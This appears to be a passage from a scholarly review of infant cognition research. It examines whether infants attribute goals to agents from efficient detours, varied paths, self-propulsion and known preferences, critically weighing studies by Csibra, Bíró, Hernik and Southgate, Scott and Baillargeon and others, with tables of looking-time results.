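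The average probably overstates the true effect. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which often happens when researchers leave disappointing small studies unpublished. The largest effect, d = 2.75, came from a sample of 14. Wik suspects unpublished results but considers the average a good estimate because the selection criteria were broad. But all the included papers had passed peer review, and broad criteria can't recover results that nobody published. Small studies may also have larger effects for other reasons, for example if they test older infants. The average effect was 0.83 for infants of 12 to 14 months, compared with a non-significant 0.19 for those of three and a half months. But the effect didn't rise steadily with age, since it was larger at six to seven months (0.57) than at eight to ten (0.32).

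The average of zero in the controls is also hard to interpret. Small studies had extreme results in the controls too, but in the opposite direction. One of the 17 conditions was Liu and Spelke's third group, in which infants who had seen only pointless jumps still expected efficient movement once a barrier was in the way. Including this group raises the average, so infants in the other controls may have slightly preferred the new movement. That would be the normal response for infants who had learned only which movement was familiar.

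In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025) tested whether 12-month-olds expect a helper to make another agent's task easier. Two experiments found no sign of it, with Bayes factors of 0.54 and 0.11. To check that infants understood what the other agent was trying to do, the researchers tested 24 more infants. An adult would say that a yellow circle wanted to reach a strawberry, and a green square removed the obstacle in its way. The infants looked for 17.3 seconds on average when the circle took a needless detour and 10.0 seconds when it went straight, with a Bayes factor of about 324 in favour of a difference.

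The two null results appear in the same paper, which makes selective publication a less likely explanation for the third result. But the experiment does not show whether infants were responding to efficiency or frequency. During familiarisation, the circle had taken the long way when it was alone and the short way whenever the square cleared a gap. An infant could have learned that pattern and been surprised when the circle ignored a gap that the square had just opened. She would have had to apply the pattern to a slightly different layout, but a 12-month-old should be able to do that. The 1995 experiment is stronger evidence on this point because its infants had never seen the circle go straight to its target.

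In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, a preregistered meta-analysis of 76 studies with 1,899 infants, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) found that infants respond both to what looks new and to what is new in meaning. Sceptics are therefore right that visual novelty may explain part of any looking-time result. A detour task partly avoids this problem, because visual novelty would make infants look longer at the new path, which is the opposite of the predicted result.

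### Before infants can reach

Three-month-olds provide the best test of the motor-experience account because they can't yet pick things up. Researchers can give them some of this experience with "sticky mittens", which are covered in Velcro so that a toy sticks to them when the infant bats at it. Skerry and colleagues used these mittens in 2013, then showed infants a person reaching over a barrier for a ball. Once the barrier was gone, infants who had used sticky mittens looked longer when the person still reached in an arc than when the person reached directly. Infants without effective practice looked equally long at both.

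This supports the motor account only in part. The practice had involved no barriers and no curved reaches, so it can't have taught the infants when a curved reach makes sense. They must have relied partly on something they already knew. Other studies found that practice taught infants surprisingly little, since they treated another person's reach as aimed at a goal only if that person wore the same mittens and touched the same toys.

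Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, suspected that lifting a ball is hard for infants to understand because they can't see the ball's weight or the force of the grip. They therefore tested 152 untrained infants of about three and a half months, some of whom saw a simpler action in which a person touched the ball and it lit up. The infants first watched the person repeatedly reach over a barrier. Then the barrier disappeared, and they saw the person reach both directly and in a needless arc.

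| What infants saw | Infants | Needless arc | Direct reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloved hand lifts the ball | 20 | 18.0 seconds | 16.8 seconds |
| Bare hand lifts the ball | 20 | 9.7 seconds | 8.0 seconds |
| Ball lights up at a touch | 20 | 15.4 seconds | 12.4 seconds |
| The same, but the barrier had been out of the way | 20 | 8.8 seconds | 10.1 seconds |
| Ball lights up without a touch, after a short delay | 20 | 15.3 seconds | 16.4 seconds |
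| Replication: ball lights up at a touch | 26 | 12.2 seconds | 7.8 seconds |
| Replication: no touch, short delay | 26 | 11.4 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

The results with lifting were weak. Infants looked significantly longer at the arc when the hand was bare (p = .043) but not when it wore a glove, and the two groups did not differ reliably. The results with the light were much clearer. A gap of two centimetres and half a second between hand and ball was enough to abolish the effect. The contrast between touch and no touch held up well (p = .003) in the replication, which Liu and colleagues preregistered and ran with experimenters who did not know what each infant was seeing.

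This rules out the strong form of the motor account, which holds that infants can't understand an action until they can perform it. The result is also hard to explain by exposure. If exposure mattered most, lifting should have produced the clearer result, because three-month-olds often see people lift things but have probably seen few balls that glow when touched.

An anonymous reviewer pointed out a simpler explanation that the experiments leave open. Infants may notice a barrier's absence only when the hand follows a path on which the barrier used to matter. They would then look longer at the arc because something is missing from the scene, without expecting a more efficient reach. The control group doesn't exclude this, because its barrier had never been on the path. Comparing solid walls with arches that a hand could pass through would help distinguish the two explanations. Until someone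 does this, the results are better evidence that young infants connect an obstacle with a reach than that they assess effort.

Woo and colleagues tested what 3-month-olds see as the goal of a reach. Some infants saw a person reach for the same object wherever it was, and others saw her reach to the same place whatever object was there. Each group then treated whatever had stayed the same, the object or the place, as the goal. Learners who only track regularities could do the same if they can track objects as well as paths. But infants drew no such inference when the person's movements were passive, so a regularity alone was not enough.

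In *Knowing before doing*, Liu and Almeida (2023) pooled and reanalysed data from individual infants. The data covered 650 infants between two and four months old, in 30 conditions, and they dropped 31 infants whose data had an unusually large influence. In their exploratory Bayesian analysis of the tasks with two possible goals, infants looked about 3.4 seconds longer at a change of goal if they had seen clear evidence of whether the person was after an object or a place. The estimated effect of mittens training was about one second, and its interval included zero.

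This suggests that young infants need good evidence more than practice. However, only three of the 18 conditions in that analysis gave infants such clear evidence, and those three included just 60 infants before exclusions. Every effect was also uncertain in a more complicated version of the model, although that version fitted the data less well. The benefits of mittens in individual studies may also come from something other than movement. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026) point out that an infant who plays with sticky mittens also gains information about what happens when a hand meets a toy.

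### How much the sceptics can explain

Frequency learning is currently the best explanation of where infants look when they have only a moment to predict an action. It explains why they often look at the old place after two objects change positions, and why this happens with fish and pigs as well as hands. It could also explain some looking times in the choice task, if infants associate an agent with an object. But results with Woodward's rod and Luo and Baillargeon's box with a handle suggest that infants don't form such associations with just anything that moves. A sceptic would therefore have to add that infants learn more readily from things that seem to act by themselves, which is already part of the theory that infants attribute goals.

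Tracking paths and habits doesn't explain the detour results so well. A sceptic can argue that infants have learned a broader regularity from daily life, that things go straight unless something is in the way. But that alone doesn't explain the results with Liu and Spelke's high and low jumps, or why 12-month-olds inferred a hidden obstacle from a jump. The more of these cases the regularity is extended to explain, the more it resembles the efficiency principle, learned from experience.

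Motor experience explains why infants anticipate some grips before others and why practice can help them. It does not explain how infants who can't reach respond to a needless arc, or how older infants interpret jumps and physically impossible arm movements. A weaker version of the account remains possible, in which practice makes infants quicker or more reliable at using what they already understand. Daum and colleagues describe a study by Gredebäck and Melinder that fits this version. Six-month-olds watching someone being fed did not look ahead to the goal, but their pupils responded differently to sensible and senseless ways of feeding. Anticipatory looks appeared later than this pupil response and depended more on experience.

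## Whether the path must vary, and whether the mover must look alive

The sceptics' appeal to habit is weaker when a mover reaches the same end by different paths, because there is less of a habit to learn. If infants rely on this pattern, called equifinality, to attribute goals, they should do so more readily when the path varies, and perhaps only then.

The jumping-circle experiment can't show whether the path must vary or whether the mover must look alive, because its displays contained too many cues at once. *The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy* (Biro, Csibra and Gergely, 2007) lists them. The small circle started moving by itself, the two circles expanded and contracted in turn as if responding to each other, and they appeared on different sides of the screen on different trials. Infants in the control group saw all of this too and formed no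 expectation, so the cues were not sufficient, though any of them might still have been necessary.

### Forced and free variation

Forced variation follows a change in the situation. For example, the mover jumps higher on the second trial because the wall is higher. Free variation occurs when nothing relevant has changed, as when a box goes round the left end of a wall on one trial and the right end on the next, and both routes are equally short.

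When obstacles force a movement to vary, the variation is good evidence about the movement's goal. If a ball just clears a low wall, a medium one and a high one, and lands in the same place each time, it moves as an efficient agent would if its goal were to reach that place. On most other explanations, this pattern would be an odd coincidence. The variation is weaker evidence about whether the ball controls its own movement, because a skilled thrower could make an ordinary ball follow the same paths.

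Free variation is better evidence about the mover. If the path differs while the wall, the target and the starting point stay the same, the difference must come from the mover or from something out of sight. But free variation alone doesn't show that the mover has a goal, since a dead leaf blown by gusts of wind also takes a different path each time.

Extending the earlier invented example shows how much free variation could matter. Suppose a box can go round the left end of a wall, round the right end, or straight through, and that pushing through has a utility 2 units lower than either detour. With β = 1, a box whose goal is on the far side takes each detour with probability 1/(2 + e⁻²), or about 0.47. An aimless box takes each path a third of the time. A box with a fixed habit always repeats one path, which is equally likely to be any of the three. The observer starts by giving these three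 hypotheses equal weight.

| | Left four times | Left, right, left, right |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sequence if the box has the goal | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| If the box is aimless | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| If the box has a fixed habit | 0.333 | 0 |
| Probability of the goal after four detours | 0.12 | 0.80 |

The goal predicts both sequences equally well, so variation helps only by ruling out the habit. An observer who already knew that things of this kind don't have fixed habits would therefore reach 0.80 even after four identical detours. Some researchers propose something similar about infants and human hands.

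### A box that goes round both ends

Kamewari and others (2005) gave 6.5-month-olds a detour task with real movers: a person, a humanoid robot and a box that moved by itself. According to Biro and colleagues, the infants attributed a goal to the person and the robot but not to the box. This seemed to show that infants this young attribute goals only to humans and things that resemble them.

Csibra (2008), in *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, tested a different explanation, that infants had not attributed a goal to the box because it took the same path on every trial. When the box sometimes went round the left side of the obstacle and sometimes round the right, infants of the same age did attribute a goal to it. The box had no more human features than before, and this was free variation because both routes were efficient.

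The study also had a control condition in which the box made its movements without a barrier constraining them. Liu and Spelke point out that results from such controls are ambiguous, because infants who see a pointless detour may find no goal in it, or may suspend their predictions about an agent that seems irrational. We can therefore infer little from the control group's behaviour about what those infants thought the box was doing, though this doesn't weaken the result for the box with a barrier in its way.

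Csibra's conclusion that variability is the single most important behavioural cue for identifying a goal-directed agent may be too strong. Csibra's display and the one with Kamewari's box came from different laboratories, and another difference between them could have contributed to the contrasting results. *Goal attribution without agency cues* (Csibra, Gergely and colleagues, 1999) had earlier found that 9-month-olds applied the efficiency principle to jumping circles but 6-month-olds did not, even though the circles' positions varied between trials. The younger infants may have failed because the layout produced this variation, so they never saw the circle take a different path when it could have repeated the old one. Flat shapes on a screen may also have been harder for them than a real box.

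### Pushing hands and a wooden rod

In Woodward's choice tasks, the hand always approached the same way and only touched or held the toy. Király, Jovanovic and colleagues (2003), in *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy*, thought this could explain why infants formed no expectation when an actor laid the back of her hand on a toy. People seldom touch an object just to stay in contact with it, and infants may need to see something happen to the toy before they can separate the action from its purpose.

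They repeated the experiment, except that after contact the back of the hand kept moving and pushed the toy to a new spot on the stage. Once the infants had habituated, they swapped the toys' positions, and the hand pushed either the same toy or the other one. Each age group had 16 infants.

| Age group | Infants who looked longer when the hand pushed the other toy | Average look on the first test trial, other toy | Average look on the first test trial, same toy |
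|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 | 5.8 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
| 8 months | 12 | 4.0 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| 10 months | 14 | 5.2 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

Over all the test trials, the difference was significant at eight months (p < .01) and ten months (p < .005) but not at six. The effect did not differ reliably between the ages (p = .296), so these results are not good evidence that something changes between six and eight months. Király and colleagues suspected that 6-month-olds could not tell which toy was which after a screen had hidden them, because the toys were alike in size, colour and texture and differed clearly only in shape. When Jovanovic and others used toys that differed in three features, 6-month-olds looked longer when the other toy was pushed.

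Woodward suggested a simpler explanation. Only one toy had moved during habituation, so infants might have looked longer because a different toy was now moving. The best evidence against this is another experiment by Jovanovic and others, in which a mechanical claw picked up a toy and carried it to a new place. The toy moved just as noticeably, yet 6-month-olds did not look longer when the claw moved the other toy. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on a null result. Király and colleagues also did not test their own group of infants who saw the hand stop at the toy, so their claim about the effect depends on a comparison with Woodward's earlier study.

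A visible effect was apparently enough for infants to attribute a goal to the back of a hand, but not to a claw. To explain this, Király and colleagues propose that infants already class hands as agents because they have seen them do things in many different ways. They have no such experience of claws, and this claw behaved identically every time. A dripping tap also repeats the same movement, and nobody thinks its goal is to fill the sink. On this proposal, infants use variation, seen or remembered, to judge that a thing can have goals, and use the effect to identify the goal. They need neither cue in the display to interpret an ordinary grasp, because they remember how hands behave and expect a grasping hand to take the object somewhere.

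Bíró and Leslie (2007) tested combinations of these cues in the choice task. They found that 6-month-olds attributed a goal to an unfamiliar poking hand if its approach varied. Older infants, up to 12 months, attributed a goal to a wooden rod if it moved by itself and had a salient effect on the toy, but 6-month-olds did so only if the rod also reached the toy in varied ways. Together with Csibra's box, this is the best evidence that variation can be necessary, at least for a young infant and an unfamiliar object. The result is hard to explain by extra attention to the toy, since a varying path makes the rod more interesting, not the toy.

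### When something else starts the movement

Many theorists have supposed that infants first identify which things move by themselves and attribute goals only to those. Biro and colleagues distinguish three versions of this idea. According to the mandatory-link hypothesis, infants must see that a thing is self-propelled before they attribute a goal to it. According to the exclusive-link hypothesis, they can attribute a goal without seeing this, but not if they have evidence that something else set the thing moving. The probabilistic-link hypothesis, the weakest of the three, is only that infants are more likely to attribute goals to things that move by themselves.

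The 1999 study tested whether an object must look alive for infants to attribute a goal to it. An object flew in from beyond the edge of the screen, so infants never saw what had started it. It followed a smooth arc, as a thrown ball would, and landed beside a target. A rectangle in the middle varied in height, and the object always flew just high enough to clear it. Once the rectangle was gone, infants of nine and 12 months looked longer at the familiar arc than at a new, straight approach.

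In the control condition, the height of the arc still varied with the height of the rectangle, but the rectangle hung in the air and left the straight route open. These infants showed no expectation at test. The obstacle must therefore make the change in path necessary, and a path that merely varies with the surroundings is not enough. A further experiment ruled out the possibility that infants had generalised agency from another object to the flying one. These results contradict the mandatory link, unless infants assume that anything is self-propelled until they learn otherwise.

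Biro and colleagues tested that assumption with 42 infants aged 12 months. This time a yellow circle visibly ran into a stationary red one and knocked it into the air. The red circle cleared columns of three different heights and always landed next to a blue circle. With the column gone, infants again looked longer at the arc than at the straight path (F(1,40) = 4.61, p < .05). This result counts against the exclusive link, although the effect was modest and the experiment had no control group. The result also leaves open whose goal the infants had in mind. An adult who saw someone throw a ball neatly over three different walls would attribute the goal to the thrower, and these infants may have expected the yellow circle to send the red one straight to the blue one.

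The last experiment removed the evidence the path had provided. Eighty-three 12-month-olds saw the red circle move straight across an empty screen to the blue one. For one group, the red circle set off as soon as the yellow circle hit it. For the other, it waited half a second after the hit, so it looked self-propelled. All the infants then saw three events: the red circle jumped over a new obstacle, bumped into the obstacle, or hopped over nothing.

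Infants who had seen the delay looked longer at the pointless hop than at the jump (p < .02) or the bump (p < .007). Those who had seen the immediate launch looked about equally long at all three, so the source of the motion mattered. But if the first group thought the red circle's goal was to reach the blue one, they should also have looked longer at the bump than at the jump, and they didn't. The effect of the hop appeared in only two of the six orders in which infants saw the events.

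Biro and colleagues suggest, after the fact, that the infants were undecided whether the goal was to reach the blue circle or to get away from the yellow one. A bump into the obstacle would still be a successful escape. As evidence that individual infants had left both goals open, they report a correlation of 0.825 between how much longer each infant looked at the hop than at the jump and how much longer it looked at the hop than at the bump. This correlation is poor evidence for two goals, because both differences include the same looking time for the hop. Even if an infant's three looking times were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation would be about 0.5, and it would be higher if looking times for the hop varied more than the other two.

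Only the probabilistic version of the link is still plausible, and the evidence for it is partial. It also fits the earlier finding that infants did not expect a box to choose consistently when it had a handle. The box went straight to its object, so its path gave little evidence of a goal, and doubt about who controlled it could have been enough to change what infants expected. The launched circle's path gave more evidence of a goal because it had cleared three different columns. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration*, a 2013 paper, also cites several findings that simple self-initiated motion is neither necessary nor sufficient for infants to attribute goal-directed agency. Many of these findings have received little attention because they come from control conditions. Gedai, Miklósi and Abdai (2026) report a link between animacy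 and goals in dogs in *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs*.

### An agent or a goal

Cues to agency and cues to goals can come from different objects in the same scene. Biro and colleagues discuss an experiment by Rochat and others in which one disc chased another. The fleeing disc changed speed and direction unpredictably, while the pursuer followed it at a constant speed. Young infants could tell this chase from a display in which the discs made the same movements independently, but that leaves open which disc looked alive to them. The fleeing disc moved more freely, while the pursuer adjusted its path to a target, as a simple heat-seeking device would.

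Taking turns may be another cue to agency. Shimizu and Johnson (2004) showed infants a faceless oval object that could take turns responding to someone. In a choice task, infants attributed a goal to the object only if it moved by itself, took turns in this way and also rotated on its axis before its approach. To adults, the rotation looked like turning away from one toy and choosing the other. Beier and Carey (2013) add that infants who watch such an exchange as bystanders are more inclined to see an intentional agent if the exchange could be taken as social.

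These results don't fit easily with Csibra's proposal that infants interpret goals and communication with separate systems. In 2003 there was no evidence that infants of up to a year transferred anything from one system to the other. If they don't, an object's taking part in a conversation shouldn't make infants more likely to see its later approach to a toy as goal-directed. The systems could still be separate if the conversation marked the object as an agent and the turn provided the evidence about its goal.

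An agent doesn't have to look like an animal. In Meltzoff's work, 18-month-olds who had watched a person fail at a task did what the person had meant to do, but they didn't after watching a machine. Johnson and others then found that 15-month-olds would also complete the intended actions of a non-human agent that had a face, moved by itself and responded to others. Infants also seem to distinguish agents from living bodies. According to *There's something inside*, a 2021 paper on children's ideas about animate agents, infants show no surprise when a self-propelled box without fur or similar features turns out to be hollow, unless they have evidence that a person interacts with it socially. Robson and Kuhlmeier conclude that infants limit goals to "animate and animated entities", a category broad enough to include most of these objects, though the launched circle is a difficult case.

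Infants can probably attribute a goal to a mover that looks familiar, even without seeing the behaviour they associate with it. In studies by Biro and Leslie and by Sommerville and others, infants first had a chance to associate the appearance of an object or a hand with cues such as varied movement. They later attributed a goal when only the appearance was present. Gaze measures show a similar advantage for familiar movers. *Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions*, a 2024 modelling paper, reports that infants begin to look ahead to a grasping hand's target at about seven months, but to a mechanical claw's target only some months later. Adam and Elsner (2020) found in *The impact of salient action effects* that by 11 months, infants look ahead to a grasping hand's target whether or not the grasp has a salient effect.

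Király and colleagues describe an experiment in which the mover was unfamiliar and its path did not vary. A flat figure kept taking the same path to a target, although a more efficient one was open. The layout then changed, opening a new and better route. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the figure took the better route than when it repeated its old path. They seem to have concluded that the figure could move in only one way. Liu and Spelke's 6-month-olds still expected efficiency after seeing only pointless jumps, but the ball they watched had jumped to several different heights. The displays and ages also differed, so this comparison is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that free variation mainly marks a mover as an agent, and that infants then need an efficient path, a repeated choice or a visible effect to work out its goal. Forced variation, in which the path changes just as the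 obstacles require, can also be evidence of the goal itself, even when something else pushed the mover.

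## Whether infants need to know what an agent prefers

Since Luo and Baillargeon's experiment with the box, researchers have repeated the one-object task with human and non-human agents, and with infants from 3.5 to 12.5 months old. The infants still form no expectation about which object the agent will approach once there are two. On the preference account, they attribute a goal but can't use it to predict the agent's choice, because they don't know which object the agent prefers.

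If infants need to know what an agent prefers, they can rarely use goals to predict its actions, since new objects and people come into view all the time. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* gives the example of one person chasing another through a crowd. An observer who had to know the pursuer's preferences would stop expecting the chase to continue as soon as the two ran past a stranger.

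Hernik and Southgate also noticed that the one-object task differs from the ordinary choice task in two ways. First, the agent's options change between familiarisation and test, which is what the preference account relies on. Second, the agent never chooses one object over another during familiarisation, so infants may have too little evidence to attribute any goal to the agent. To find out which difference matters, the researchers kept the single object and gave infants another kind of evidence about the goal.

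### A detour to the only object

In the study, 48 nine-month-olds, divided into three groups of 16, watched animations. A red block entered at the top of the screen, went round a brick wall and stopped beside an object. The object stood in the same place on all four familiarisation trials, but the wall's width varied, and the block adjusted its detour to match. At test, the object stood on the opposite side of the screen, with a new object in its old place. The block then went either to the new object or, by a mirror-image path, to the old one.

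A second group of infants saw the same movements with no wall. The remaining group saw them with a wall so short that the block took a longer path around it than necessary.

| What the infants saw | Block went to the new object | Block went to the old object | Infants who looked longer when it went to the new object |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detour that the wall required | 10.8 seconds | 7.4 seconds | 12 of 16 |
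| The same detour with no wall | 5.1 seconds | 6.0 seconds | 7 of 16 |
| The same detour round a short wall | 7.6 seconds | 9.7 seconds | 8 of 16 |

The difference was significant in the group that had seen necessary detours (p = .029) but not in the others (p = .28 and p = .49). Direct comparisons between the groups supported this result but were only just significant (p = .038 against no wall and p = .048 against the short wall). Hernik timed the looks himself, but a second person who did not know the hypothesis also timed some of them, and their timings agreed almost perfectly.

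The new object first appeared just before the test, so no infant in any of the three groups knew whether the block preferred it to the old one. Infants who had seen an efficient detour still expected the block to go to its old object, so not knowing the block's preference did not stop them from making a prediction.

The short-wall group addressed the objection that infants might have treated the wall as an option the block had rejected, which would make the one-object task a choice task again. The block passed a wall in this group too, but the infants formed no expectation. Even if the objection were right, it wouldn't support the preference account, because a preference for an object over a wall doesn't show whether the block would also prefer that object to a cylinder.

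All three groups also saw the block reach the same object by detours of different widths, so they had the same evidence of equifinality. That evidence was not enough without a wall to make the detours necessary. The experiment can't show that efficiency would have been enough without variation, because the efficient detours also varied.

The main weakness of the design is that both control groups watched an agent that wasted effort, whereas the agent in the ordinary one-object task goes straight to its object. Infants in the control groups may instead have looked equally long because they had stopped trying to predict a block that behaved strangely.

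### From opening a box to choosing a toy

Szilvia Bíró, Stephan Verschoor and Lot Coenen published an experiment in 2011 that includes the missing comparison. *Learning about goals*, Verschoor's 2014 doctoral thesis at Leiden University, describes it in detail. Fifty-two 12-month-olds watched a hand take the only toy on a stage. For 18 of them, the toy was inside a transparent box, so the hand had to open the lid first. For another 18, the toy was in front of the box, but the hand opened the box anyway. The other 16 saw a plain grasp with no box. At test, the box was absent and there was a second toy on the stage.

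Only the infants who had seen the hand open the box for a reason looked longer when the hand took the new toy (p = .007). Infants who saw the plain grasp formed no expectation, even though the grasp was efficient, and the same was true of the box's straight approach in Luo and Baillargeon's study. Infants who saw the pointless opening had watched an equally long and complicated action, so extra interest in the box is not a good explanation for the difference.

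These infants learned about a goal from how the hand got past an obstacle, then applied what they had learned to a choice between two toys. Verschoor takes this as evidence that infants have a single concept of a goal, which they can apply based on either efficiency or choice. If they instead had separate concepts for planning and liking, evidence about how an agent plans might give them no reason to expect anything about what it likes.

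Evidence of a single concept would be stronger if seeing an agent choose also led infants to expect it to act efficiently. Verschoor suggests showing infants someone who repeatedly picks one of two toys, then testing whether they expect her to reach efficiently for that toy when it is alone, but not for the toy she never picked. The unpicked toy might not work as a control, however. Liu and Spelke's 6-month-olds expected a ball to make an efficient jump even after they had seen it make only pointless ones. If infants expect efficiency from almost any agent, they will look longer at a wasteful reach for either toy, and the experiment won't show whether her choices affected what they expected.

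### Trouble as a sign of liking

The journal published Hernik and Southgate's paper with three commentaries. Yuyan Luo and You-jung Choi accepted the results but rejected the conclusion, as did Kuhlmeier and Robson. Both pairs thought that infants naturally see a straight approach to a lone object as aimed at that object. On their view, infants still need a reason to expect the agent to keep pursuing it when there is something else to pursue, and the wall gave them one. Luo and Choi proposed that an agent that goes to a lot of trouble to reach an object must like it, and that infants expect a strong enough liking to persist when a new object appears.

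Hernik and Southgate, in *Theories, evidence and intuitions about infants’ attributions of goals*, made three objections to this proposal. First, the wasteful detours followed the same path and took the same time as the necessary ones, so Luo and Choi need to explain why infants didn't count them as trouble. Second, Luo and Choi also describe the straight approach in the 2005 experiment as efficient, so it is unclear why infants didn't infer a liking there. Third, efficiency can help infants identify a goal when persistence isn't at issue. In the chase experiments, for example, infants expected the pursuer to catch up with its target before they had seen it do so.

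A defender of Luo and Choi could answer the first two objections by weighing the reward of reaching a goal against the effort it takes. Effort is good evidence that an agent likes its goal only if the agent couldn't have reached it with less. Someone who walks two miles to a bakery because the bridge is closed probably likes the bread, but someone who circles the block for two miles and then enters the bakery next door may just like walking. A short, straight approach is efficient, but it takes so little effort that it is weak evidence of liking.

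An invented example shows how this could produce an expectation about a new object. Suppose an object can be worth anything from 0 to 10 units to an agent, with all values equally likely. If the agent spends 1 unit of effort to reach an object, that object must be worth at least 1 unit to it, and there is a 55% chance that the agent likes it more than a new one. If the agent spends 6 units, the object must be worth at least 6, and the chance rises to 80%. An observer who knows nothing in particular about the new object can therefore guess that the agent will probably like it less than something it has worked hard to reach.

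A moderate version of the preference account can accommodate the result, but only if infants see a short trip round a wall as a real sacrifice. If the detour takes 2 units of effort and a straight approach takes 1, the probability rises only from 55% to 60%, which seems too small to produce the looking-time pattern. Hernik and Southgate's explanation is simpler, because the detour only has to show what the block was trying to reach.

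Luo and Choi also argued that once infants have identified something as an agent, they assume that its actions have goals. Hernik and Southgate replied that infants sometimes fail to attribute a goal even to a person, as when Woodward's actor laid the back of her hand on a toy. This is a good reply to the claim that infants attribute a goal to everything an agent does, but infants could still assume a goal by default and drop that assumption when a gesture is unusual.

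Bíró's commentary was closer to their own view, and they largely agreed with it. But they were wary of describing the evidence as "means selection", because infants don't attribute a goal to an agent that chooses an inefficient means. They also noted that infants don't always need to see an agent adjust to changing obstacles. In Kamewari's experiment, infants attributed goals to a person and a humanoid robot even though each got round an obstacle the same way every time.

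Researchers still disagree about whether infants who watch a plain approach to a lone object attribute a goal that their looking times don't reveal. Hernik and Southgate acknowledge that, as adults, they share the intuition that such an approach probably has a goal. They also agree with Kuhlmeier and Robson that relying on one kind of task is risky, and suggest checking whether a plain approach activates brain regions involved in goal attribution. But on either side's interpretation, the original claim is wrong, because infants can predict what an agent will do without knowing its preferences among the objects now present.

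Evidence of what an agent prefers can still be useful. Hernik and Southgate propose that in an ordinary choice task, infants attribute a goal because they see the agent choose one object over another. On their proposal, either choice or efficiency can serve as evidence of a goal, and infants don't need both.

### When the agent wastes effort

Evidence from choice and evidence from efficiency can also conflict. Verschoor and Bíró (2012) tested 143 infants of seven and nine months with a bear and a ball, in an experiment that Verschoor also reports in the thesis. In every condition, infants saw a hand always take the same toy. In one condition, each toy was inside a transparent box, which the hand had to open first. In another, the toys stood in front of the boxes, but the hand opened a box anyway. In the third, there were no boxes, and the hand made the movements of opening one in the air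 before it grasped the toy. At test, the toys had changed places and the hand grasped one of them directly.

Infants who had seen the hand open a box to get the toy looked longer when it later took the other toy (p = .013). Those who had seen the hand wave in the air did not look longer at either choice. So in these two conditions, a consistent choice led infants to expect the same choice again only if the action was also efficient.

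More strangely, infants in the empty-box condition looked longer when the hand took the same toy as before (p = .025), as though they had expected it to return to the same side of the stage. Verschoor and Bíró suggest that the box drew attention to the place where the hand acted. Sceptics say infants do roughly this in general, but the effect appeared only when the hand had taken the ball.

Some adults who watched the films thought the hand had opened the box to put the toy inside, which would mean the opening was not wasted. Verschoor and Bíró doubt that infants this young could infer an outcome they had never seen, and point out that the inference would itself depend on asking what the opening was for.

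They conclude that efficiency takes priority over choice. A more cautious conclusion is that visibly wasted effort can cancel the evidence that a choice would otherwise provide. Waste seems to matter less to adults. If someone always waved a hand in the air before taking the bear, most adults would find this odd but still expect the person to take the bear next time. A defender of the teleological stance can reply to Premack and Premack that an observer may learn what an agent wants from its choices and then notice that it pursues this inefficiently. Seven- and nine-month-olds apparently don't do this when the choice and the waste are part of the same action.

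### When the better toy takes more effort

*Do Infants Really Expect Agents to Act Efficiently?* (Scott and Baillargeon, 2013) found that 16-month-olds expected a person to make extra effort for a toy she preferred, which seems to be the opposite result. This was a control condition in a study with a different purpose. Scott and Baillargeon wanted a test in which every action was ordinary, because the inefficient action in a detour task is usually an odd one, such as a jump over nothing, and a sceptic can say that infants look longer because they rarely see such things.

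An actor sat behind two identical toy pigs, each on a support that she could pull towards her. She took the left pig on some trials and the right one on others. An experimenter then put one pig under a transparent cover and the other in an open container. Getting the covered pig now took an extra step, lifting the cover. Each infant saw the actor take hold of just one support.

Another group of infants saw an apple and a pig, and the actor always took the apple. In the test, the apple was under the cover. A second experiment varied what the actor could see instead of what she had to do. One toy was under an opaque cover, and the other was under a clear cover but hidden from the infant by a small screen.

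| What the actor could choose from | She went for the harder one | She went for the easier one |
|---|---|---|
| Two pigs, one needing an extra step | 19.7 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| Two pigs, with the openings turned so that ease differed for actor and infant | 17.9 seconds | 11.5 seconds |
| The apple, needing an extra step, or a pig | 13.1 seconds | 18.1 seconds |
| Two pigs, one hidden from her | 14.1 seconds | 8.2 seconds |
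| The apple, hidden from her, or a visible pig | 9.3 seconds | 15.8 seconds |

All five differences were significant. With two pigs, infants expected the actor to take the one she could get more easily, even when it was not the easier one for the infants to get. With an apple and a pig, they expected her to take the apple. This is good evidence that infants use information about preferences when they have it, because the same cover led to opposite expectations depending on what the actor had chosen before.

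Only eight infants saw each event in each condition, and the effects were about three times as large as the average in Wik's collection of detour studies, so they may well be smaller in a larger sample. Scott and Baillargeon also say that reaching for the hidden pig would take more mental effort, since the actor would have to keep it in mind. That is possible, but infants may simply expect people to reach for what they can see.

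Baillargeon and colleagues summarise the apple result under the heading "Consistency Trumps Efficiency", but Verschoor and Bíró found that efficiency outweighed choice. The experiments used the extra effort very differently.

| | Opening an empty box | Lifting the cover off the apple |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the infants | Seven and nine months | 16 months |
| When they saw or considered the extra effort | While learning what the hand was after | After learning what the actor liked |
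| Whether the effort helped to get the toy | No | Yes |
| What they expected at test | No continued pursuit of the chosen toy | Continued pursuit of the chosen toy |

Lifting the cover is the most efficient way to get the apple under it, so the actor is being efficient. The efficiency principle compares ways of reaching the same outcome, and does not determine whether an agent should give up an apple for a pig that is easier to reach. Infants can therefore expect an agent both to avoid wasted effort and to make a reasonable extra effort to get what it likes. Weighing rewards against effort gives the same answer, provided that the apple's advantage over the pig outweighs the effort of one extra step.

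So these findings don't clearly conflict, even if we ignore the difference in age. Infants would face a conflict if they first learned that an actor preferred the apple and then saw her get it inefficiently. Scott and Baillargeon also limit their conclusion to cases where the preferred object takes only slightly more effort to get. At some point the apple should stop being worth the effort, and an infant who still expected the actor to pursue it would be assuming something more rigid than a preference.

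### Choosing the easier of two goals

If infants compare an agent's options, they should expect it to choose the easier of two equally good goals. Scott and Baillargeon's experiment with identical pigs supports this in 16-month-olds. The evidence from younger infants gives it much less support.

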